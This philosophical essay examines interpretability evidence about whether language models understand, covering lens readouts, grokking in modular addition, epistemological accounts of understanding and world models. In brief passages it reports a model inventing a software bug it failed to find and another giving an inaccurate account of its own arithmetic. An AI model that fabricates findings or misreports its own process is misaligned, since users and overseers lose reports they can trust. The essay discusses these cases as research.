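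Coconut reasons in continuous states instead of words, but the researchers trained it by starting with written solutions and replacing the steps with these states a few at a time. The states may therefore be a compressed form of the sentences they replaced. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that is less open to this objection. It runs the same block of layers repeatedly before producing each token, and it learned to do so from ordinary text, without a special set of written reasoning steps.

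Neither method settles whether the verbal reading is correct. A defender of that reading can call a state that favours both "180" and "9" a disposition to say either. But the more alternatives a state favours, the less it resembles a word or a sentence. If a later step uses the relation between two alternatives, such as the fact that they lead to the same total, a list of likely words will omit that relation.

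### From word directions to image classifiers

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested whether a word's direction in a language model also works in a network that has never processed text. The study used 23 language models and 19 image classifiers. The classifiers had learned to assign photographs to a thousand numbered categories without ever receiving the categories' names. If a word's direction depended only on facts about words, there would be no obvious reason for it to work in these classifiers.

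An image classifier has J-lens vectors too. Each is the direction that most increases the score of one category. The vectors of two networks have different coordinates, but they may be arranged in the same shape, in which case a rotation will carry one set onto the other. Here is a made-up example with two dimensions:

| | Language model | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
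| Car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

A quarter turn, which changes (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*), moves "cat" and "car" to the right places. Someone who worked out the turn from those two words could predict the classifier's direction for "dog" without looking at it.

Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 582 to 588 category names, excluding any closely related to the 120 names they tested it on. Adding a rotated word vector to a classifier's states raised the odds of the matching category relative to the others, by about twentyfold on average. Rotating a classifier's vector into a language model raised the odds of the category's name by a similar amount. The effect was positive in both directions for all 437 pairs of networks.

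Rotations fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect, which shows that the result depends on matching each word with the right category. Replacing the classifiers' trained layers with random ones made the effect 3.5 times smaller, so most of it depends on what the layers had learned. A map that could also stretch the space did only slightly better than the rotation.

But the match is far from exact. The classifier's own vector for a category multiplied the odds of that category by more than 700,000, and the rotated vector had 23 per cent of that effect on a logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of the increase also went to sibling categories. The rotated vector raised the right category more than all its siblings in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance. Much of what carries over may be closer to the general category, such as dog, than to the specific one, such as beagle.

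### Categories that people chose

The classifiers never processed text, but people chose their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning, and decided which photographs belonged in each. A classifier that learns to reproduce those decisions is learning where English speakers draw boundaries, which would make it less surprising that its directions line up with English words.

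Murphy and Brostow's results with the DINO family support this objection. They took 14 of these label-free networks and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. The networks' directions had a shared-neighbour score with the language models of 0.140 after a correction for chance, lower than the 0.174 for the same networks with random weights. Networks that had learned from labels throughout scored 0.245. So directions that act on the output in similar ways seem to depend on training the whole network to sort things into human categories.

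V-JEPA 2, a video network, is a partial counterexample. Its main part also learned without labels, yet its directions steered other video networks, and theirs steered it, about as well as networks trained on labels steered one another. However, the classifier on top of V-JEPA 2 was trained on labelled actions and was more complex than the classifiers used with DINO. The test also compared V-JEPA 2 only with other video networks, so it doesn't show that directions learned without labels match those of a language model.

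Still, the labels can't explain all of the agreement with language models. They are arbitrary numbers that indicate which photographs belong together but not which categories are alike, so if the classifier's directions for two breeds of dog are close, that has to come from the pictures. The agreement was also well above what the researchers got by shuffling names within broad groups, which would preserve a rough division into categories such as animals and vehicles. And in DINO the ordinary activations, as opposed to the directions that act on the output, shared neighbours with the language models at 0.215, although no labels had shaped them.

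A stricter test would use categories that nobody chose for their names. A program could sort photographs by visual similarity, and a classifier could learn those groups. Researchers would add words only afterwards, to the groups that fit one. If a rotation still aligned word directions with the classifier's directions, human labelling could not explain the match. This would make it more plausible that the two kinds of network share structure because pictures and text reflect the same things, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds.

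### Word labels and that-clauses

Researchers usually describe what they find with a word, and that word can mislead even when the lens is working well. In one test, Opus 4.5 received invented search results, and the lens showed "fake" while the model read them. In another, Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and made one up, and the lens showed "fake" as it wrote. Both states get the same label, but the first seems to be about the search results and the second about what the model was doing.

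In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes describing AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes such as beliefs and desires. The central challenge, which he calls *thought logging*, is to record all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. A log entry with a that-clause could distinguish representing *that the search results are fake* from intending *that the bug should look real*. It would also record how the concepts combine and what attitude the system has to the result, which a list of tokens leaves out.

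The lens doesn't provide enough information for such a log. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the lens's list at several layers. An entry saying that the model believed something about an orange would be wrong, because the model was at most keeping oranges in mind, and there is no obvious proposition for it to have believed. To attribute a belief, researchers would need to show how the model uses the state, for example whether it relies on the state when answering questions and revises it when given contrary evidence.

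Describing a state with a that-clause can also make it look more definite than it is. After Sonnet 4.5 had read the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". A few items into a list of 80 animals, it showed nearly all of the 80, including those the model had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was representing the category the animals share, by means of the vectors for its members. The readout doesn't show that the model represented the list as containing each animal. When the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" together with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". To say the model represented that the line has forty characters would be too exact, and would attribute to it a concept of number that it may not apply when it simply breaks the line.

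This is the problem Davidson raised about the dog and the oak. One response, which Stich gave, is to accept that a state has content even if no English sentence gives it exactly. A that-clause has to give the conditions under which the state is correct, but it doesn't have to resemble the state, just as "minus five degrees" doesn't resemble the mercury in a thermometer. Researchers could find these conditions for the character count by altering the state in small steps and recording where the line breaks move. The best description might be a range of lengths, just as the best description of one of AlphaZero's unnamed ideas may be a set of chess positions.

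## What understanding requires beyond content

A state can have content even if the system that has it understands nothing. Suppose a worm turns back when a heat-sensitive cell fires, and natural selection preserved this response because it kept the worm's ancestors away from hot water. On theories that explain content by function, the firing is about heat, and it misrepresents the temperature if a chemical triggers it in cool water. But the worm understands nothing about heat. It would turn back even if the water behind it were hotter, and it cannot connect the heat with its source or with the harm heat causes.

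Arguments about language models sometimes conflate content with understanding. In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) imagines two communities that live in different worlds and share no concepts, but have identical vocabularies and patterns of word use. A model that learned only those patterns could not identify which world its words refer to, and Nissani concludes that language models understand nothing. The problem is that the same structure fits more than one world. Theories that appeal to causes or history can answer it, because the model's text came from only one of the communities. Even if the argument works, it shows only that the model's words lack definite content, not what else a model would need in order to understand.

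### What epistemologists say understanding is

Philosophers who study knowledge have proposed several accounts of understanding, most of them with humans in mind. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from a broad agreement that understanding something involves grasping connections. Jonathan Kvanvig takes these to be explanatory and conceptual links between items of information. Such items sound like statements, so his account fits language users best. Stephen Grimm holds that someone who understands a thing sees how its parts depend on one another, and so can anticipate what would change if one of them were different. Those parts can be levers and cogs, and nothing in the idea of grasping how they depend on one another requires words.

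In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory that is intelligible to them. One test of intelligibility, he argues, is whether they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Scientists usually learn a theory through words and equations, but anticipating its consequences is not itself a way of talking.

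In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin gives a large role to *exemplars*, things that draw attention to some of their own features. A paint sample exemplifies its colour but not its size. Diagrams can work similarly. An underground railway map may distort every distance and still show how the lines connect. On Elgin's account, understanding need not take the form of statements. But people must know which features of a sample matter, and they often learn this from others.

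Alison Hills makes the most explicit demand for language. In "Understanding Why" (2016) she lists abilities that someone who understands why something is so should have in the right circumstances. Applied to an engine that misfires because of a worn spark plug, they look roughly like this:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow a colleague's account of the misfire |
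| Explain in one's own words | Tell the car's owner why the engine misfires |
| Infer the result from the reason | Learn that the plug is worn and expect a misfire |
| Do the same in a similar case | Learn that an ignition coil is failing and expect a misfire |
| Find the reason from the result | Hear the misfire and trace it to the plug |
| Do the same in a similar case | Hear a different fault and trace it to its cause |

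Only the abilities to follow and to give explanations clearly require language. Someone could show the other four by what they do.

### A mechanic and a crow

Imagine a mechanic who hears a misfire, moves the suspect plug to another cylinder, notices that the misfire moves with it, and fits a new plug. Asked why the engine was misfiring, she can only say that the plug was no good. She grasps the dependence that matters in Grimm's account. Elgin could add that moving the plug in front of an apprentice exemplifies the dependence better than a lecture would. De Regt's account doesn't clearly apply, because the mechanic may have no theory of combustion. She has four or five of the six abilities on Hills's list, so it seems natural to say that she understands the fault, but not fully.

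Another mechanic follows a manual and replaces the spark plugs whenever he hears a misfire. He usually makes the same repairs as the first mechanic, but he doesn't know what to do when the ignition coil is at fault. He may even be able to recite the manual's explanation. The first mechanic understands engines better, although the second has more to say about them.

A crow cannot explain what it does. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2014) gave New Caledonian crows tubes in which food floated out of reach. The crows had learned to drop stones, and they preferred to drop them into tubes of water rather than tubes of sand. They also chose objects that sink over objects that float. But they did badly when they had to account for a tube's width, or when a hidden connection meant that stones dropped in one tube raised the water in another.

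This looks like a partial grasp of how the water level depends on what goes into the tube, but it could also be a habit of repeating whatever the crows saw bring the food closer. On Grimm's account, further experiments could decide between these, for instance by hiding the food's movement while the crows choose. On Hills's account, the crows cannot have full understanding whatever the experiments show, because they can neither follow an explanation nor give one.

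### How a small network adds

The network that adds numbers on a circle raises a different difficulty, because it performs its task almost perfectly and researchers know a great deal about how it does so. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 − 113 = 13. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement *grokking*.

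A circle with twelve positions, 30 degrees apart, makes the method easier to follow. Each number corresponds to an angle, and the cosine and sine of the angle give the number's place on the circle. To add two numbers, the network combines their cosines and sines by the rules for adding angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 9 + 5, the angles are 270 and 150 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for the 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for the 5. The first rule gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is the position of the number 2. Going past the top of the circle subtracts 12 without a separate step.

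The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer and less for the others. With 113 positions, though, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore uses five circles at once. On these, each increase of 1 moves a number by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions instead of one. For 55 + 71, some of the scores are:

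| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 12 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The answer 5 does almost as well as 13 on two of the circles, but the others rule it out. (The real network gives some circles more weight than others.)

Interventions support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also found that gradual learning preceded the network's sudden improvement. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built up the circular method until about pass 9,400. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as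 the memorised answers faded. This happened because training penalised large weights, and without this penalty or something like it the network never generalised.

### Embodying a principle and grasping it

Beckmann and Queloz regard this as a case of *principled understanding*. The network replaced thousands of separate facts with one procedure that generates them all. The procedure rests on facts about angles, and it works for sums the network had never received. They argue that this case meets the main conditions epistemologists set for explanatory understanding.

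But a slide rule also generates thousands of products by one procedure, which relies on a fact about logarithms. The slide rule *embodies* this principle, in that it works because its construction conforms to the principle, but nobody thinks it *grasps* the principle. The network differs in that it learned its procedure, though the pressure towards a simple procedure came from a penalty the researchers chose. How a system acquired a procedure also doesn't seem to determine whether it grasps the principle, since a pupil who is taught a rule can grasp it as well as one who discovers it.

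A more promising difference is what the system can do with the principle. Someone who grasps why the circle works can go backwards around it to subtract, notice that an answer must be wrong, or say what would happen with 114 positions. The network can do none of these things, because it only takes two numbers and returns a third.

Multiplication is a harder test. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network trained on modular multiplication turns it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 4 = 3⁶, which is 1. A mathematician who understood the circular method could see that it extends to multiplication in this way, but the addition network could not extend it, and a new network had to learn multiplication from examples.

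It is not even clear which principle such networks embody. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks very similar to Nanda's often learn a different method, sometimes in several imperfect copies that run in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these methods are the same at a more abstract level. If a network grasped a principle just by having workings that fit it, then which principle it grasped would depend on which description researchers preferred.

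*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model. The model uses the same 28 units to add in ordinary sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, these units compute 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. The model thus uses one procedure for several kinds of question, which is at least part of what the small network lacks.

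### Three tiers in language models

Principled understanding is the highest of three tiers that Beckmann and Queloz distinguish. The lowest is *conceptual understanding*, in which a model connects the many ways a thing can appear. Their main evidence is a direction in the activation space of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers fixed the activation along this direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

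This is good evidence of content but doubtful evidence of understanding. The worm's cell also responds the same way to many things, such as a hot spring, a fire and a sunlit pool. Beckmann and Queloz have a better case when they add that the model links the bridge to other concepts, because the worm has nothing comparable.

The middle tier is *state-of-the-world understanding*, which connects concepts into facts. A model can learn a fixed link from Michael Jordan to basketball, or it can track a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with its board. A single link seems to be at most a piece of knowledge, and Beckmann and Queloz themselves say that understanding is more than accumulated facts. Othello-GPT is a stronger example because, in a version trained on championship games, squares far from a move influenced whether the model chose it, even when they didn't affect its legality. This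 suggests some sensitivity to how the parts of a position bear on one another.

Most of the detailed evidence for the highest tier comes from the small addition network. Beckmann and Queloz admit that the network's procedure is fixed once training ends, and they distinguish this *crystallised* understanding from *fluid* understanding, the ability to find a new principle on the spot. They thought language models were weaker at the fluid kind, citing ARC, a set of puzzles in which one has to infer a rule from a few examples. Scores have since risen sharply. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026) that this model scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the puzzles. We cannot tell from a score whether a model found each rule or reached the answer some other way, but it is no longer easy to argue that models cannot solve such puzzles.

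### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that language models, unlike people, usually run several mechanisms of very different quality side by side. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one route that estimated the answer as somewhere near 92 and another that looked only at the last digits and found that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying, which is not what it had done.

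A model can also answer wrongly even though part of it works correctly. Researchers found a part of one model that correctly distinguished logically valid arguments from invalid ones, but other parts, which responded to whether the statements were plausible, often overrode it. So a wrong answer does not show that a model lacks the relevant understanding. Right answers are not proof of understanding either, since a version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews reliably turned out to be relying on the names of actors.

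In 2025 Beckmann and Queloz thought this mixture undermined the trust that understanding normally justifies. They are more accepting of it in their later paper, where they say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case correctly activates *sound circuitry* and that circuitry controls the output. Sound circuitry mirrors the structure of the task well enough to produce correct answers reliably, and it can combine rough methods, as in the addition of 36 and 59.

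One example is a network trained to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. Its errors implied impossible streets, and the researchers who trained it concluded that it had not recovered the street map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague found an accurate map inside it and traced the errors to a failure to locate the taxi on the map. Distinguishing a missing map from a failure to locate the taxi is useful to anyone who wants to repair the network. But their definition of understanding is very broad. The small addition network meets it easily, so the definition does not separate grasping a principle from embodying one.

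### Why the last domino stands

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a perfect world model, which tracks every object in a system and the rules by which the objects change, can fall short of understanding the system. Their main example, from Douglas Hofstadter's *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), is a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. The dominoes are arranged in loops and branches so that they test whether a number is prime.

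To test whether 641 is prime, someone sets up 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. The falling dominoes set off a series of tests for divisors. If a test finds one, a signal runs down a line called the divisor stretch; otherwise it runs down the prime stretch. Why does the last domino in the divisor stretch never fall when the number is 641?

A system that tracked every domino could show that the domino stayed standing because the one before it never fell, nor did the one before that, all the way back to the fact that no pattern of motion ever reached that line. This explanation is true, but it leaves out the fact that 641 is prime. The system could predict that the domino will fall for 642 and stand for 643, but only by running through the whole cascade each time. Someone who knew that the machine tests for primes could predict both results at once. De Regt takes this kind of anticipation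 without detailed calculation as a mark of understanding.

To understand why the domino stays standing, one needs to know both that 641 is prime and that the dominoes are arranged to test for divisors. Primality alone doesn't explain it, because in a badly built machine the domino might also stay standing when the input is 642.

An obvious reply is that a better world model would include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a world model can contain any abstraction, no failure of understanding could count against the theory, and the explanation comes entirely from the states. That objection is fair if theorists add such states whenever they need them. It is less convincing for trained networks, because researchers can use probes and interventions to test whether a network has a state that separates primes from other numbers, and whether its prediction for the divisor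 stretch depends on that state.

Gupta and Pruthi claim that having a world model is not enough for understanding, but they do not claim that AI systems cannot understand. They make the same point about proofs. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. A model that tracked only the validity of each step could not identify the crucial step or explain why anyone would think of it.

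### Answering for a claim or showing an ability

The example of the proof suggests that understanding involves being able to give reasons, but the example of the mechanic suggests that it is a practical ability, which the person who has it may or may not be able to describe.

The best argument for the first view applies Brandom's account of reasons to explanations. Someone who blames a fault on an old plug has to withdraw that explanation if a new plug doesn't fix it. A slide rule has no explanation to withdraw. On this view, a system understands only if it can answer for its claims, so that objections to its reasons change what it then says and does.

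Claude's account of 36 + 59 seems to fail this test. Separate processes produced the explanation and the calculation, so there was no reason to expect that correcting one would affect the other. A person who describes carrying the one has normally just done so, and if someone corrects her method, her sums will change. The model's inability to describe its own circuits is not the problem, because, as Choi points out, people don't report their neural activity when they explain themselves either.

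The argument that understanding requires practical ability goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argued that intelligent action cannot always depend on first consulting a rule, because choosing and applying a rule can itself be done intelligently or stupidly. Doing that intelligently would require consulting a further rule, and so on without end. Similarly, being able to give an explanation does not seem to guarantee the ability to use it. A student can recite one by rote, and a teacher who suspects this will set a new problem. An explanation counts as a sign of understanding because it usually comes with the ability to use it.

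*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that fluent explanation is a doubtful sign of understanding in language models, since they produce it whether or not they have anything like comprehension. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that these words do not rhyme. Its failure to write the poem suggests that giving and defending explanations is not enough for understanding.

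The practical view seems right about engines and water levels. The first mechanic treats the result of moving the plug as possible evidence against her diagnosis. That is much of the appeal of answering for a claim, and she can do it without words. But success can't be enough for understanding, or the slide rule would qualify. A system must also be able to use the same grasp of a dependence for different purposes and revise it when it fails.

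Language still matters in two ways. Some kinds of understanding, such as knowing why a proof takes the route it does, are very hard to demonstrate without explaining, though diagrams help. And only someone who can take part in a conversation can answer to *other people* for what they have claimed. That is a good reason to want explanations from a doctor or a language model, but a mechanic who cannot explain an engine may still understand it.

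### Where the dispute is verbal

Suppose two people agree about everything a mechanic can and cannot do, but one says she understands the engine and the other says she merely knows how to fix it. They disagree about how to use the word "understand". Much of the debate about AI is also a disagreement about how to use this word. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes *functional* understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience. Claiming that models have functional understanding is consistent with denying that they have human-like understanding.

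Queloz and Beckmann insist that the dispute is more than verbal, because people have to decide when to trust a model. A doctor with an unusual case can't rely on a model's 95 per cent score on a medical test, since the model might have used shortcuts to get it. She needs to know whether the model is following the connections between causes, symptoms and treatments. They argue that anyone who draws this distinction has reintroduced the concept of understanding, whatever they call it. But then a critic who draws the same distinction and prefers to call it reliability disagrees with them only about the word.

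The distinction concerns how a model works, not just what we call it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku received a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, it suggested asking about disturbed vision. Lindsey and colleagues found that this answer depended partly on an internal feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When they suppressed the feature, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a competing diagnosis. The model could have produced its original answer directly from words that often occur together, and a doctor would then have had less reason to trust it.

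Whether the same states guide a model's answers and its explanations is also a factual question, as is whether correcting one changes the other. Whether people should rely on a system's claims when nobody can hold it accountable for them is a different kind of question, and neither a definition of "understanding" nor a map of the model's circuits would answer it.
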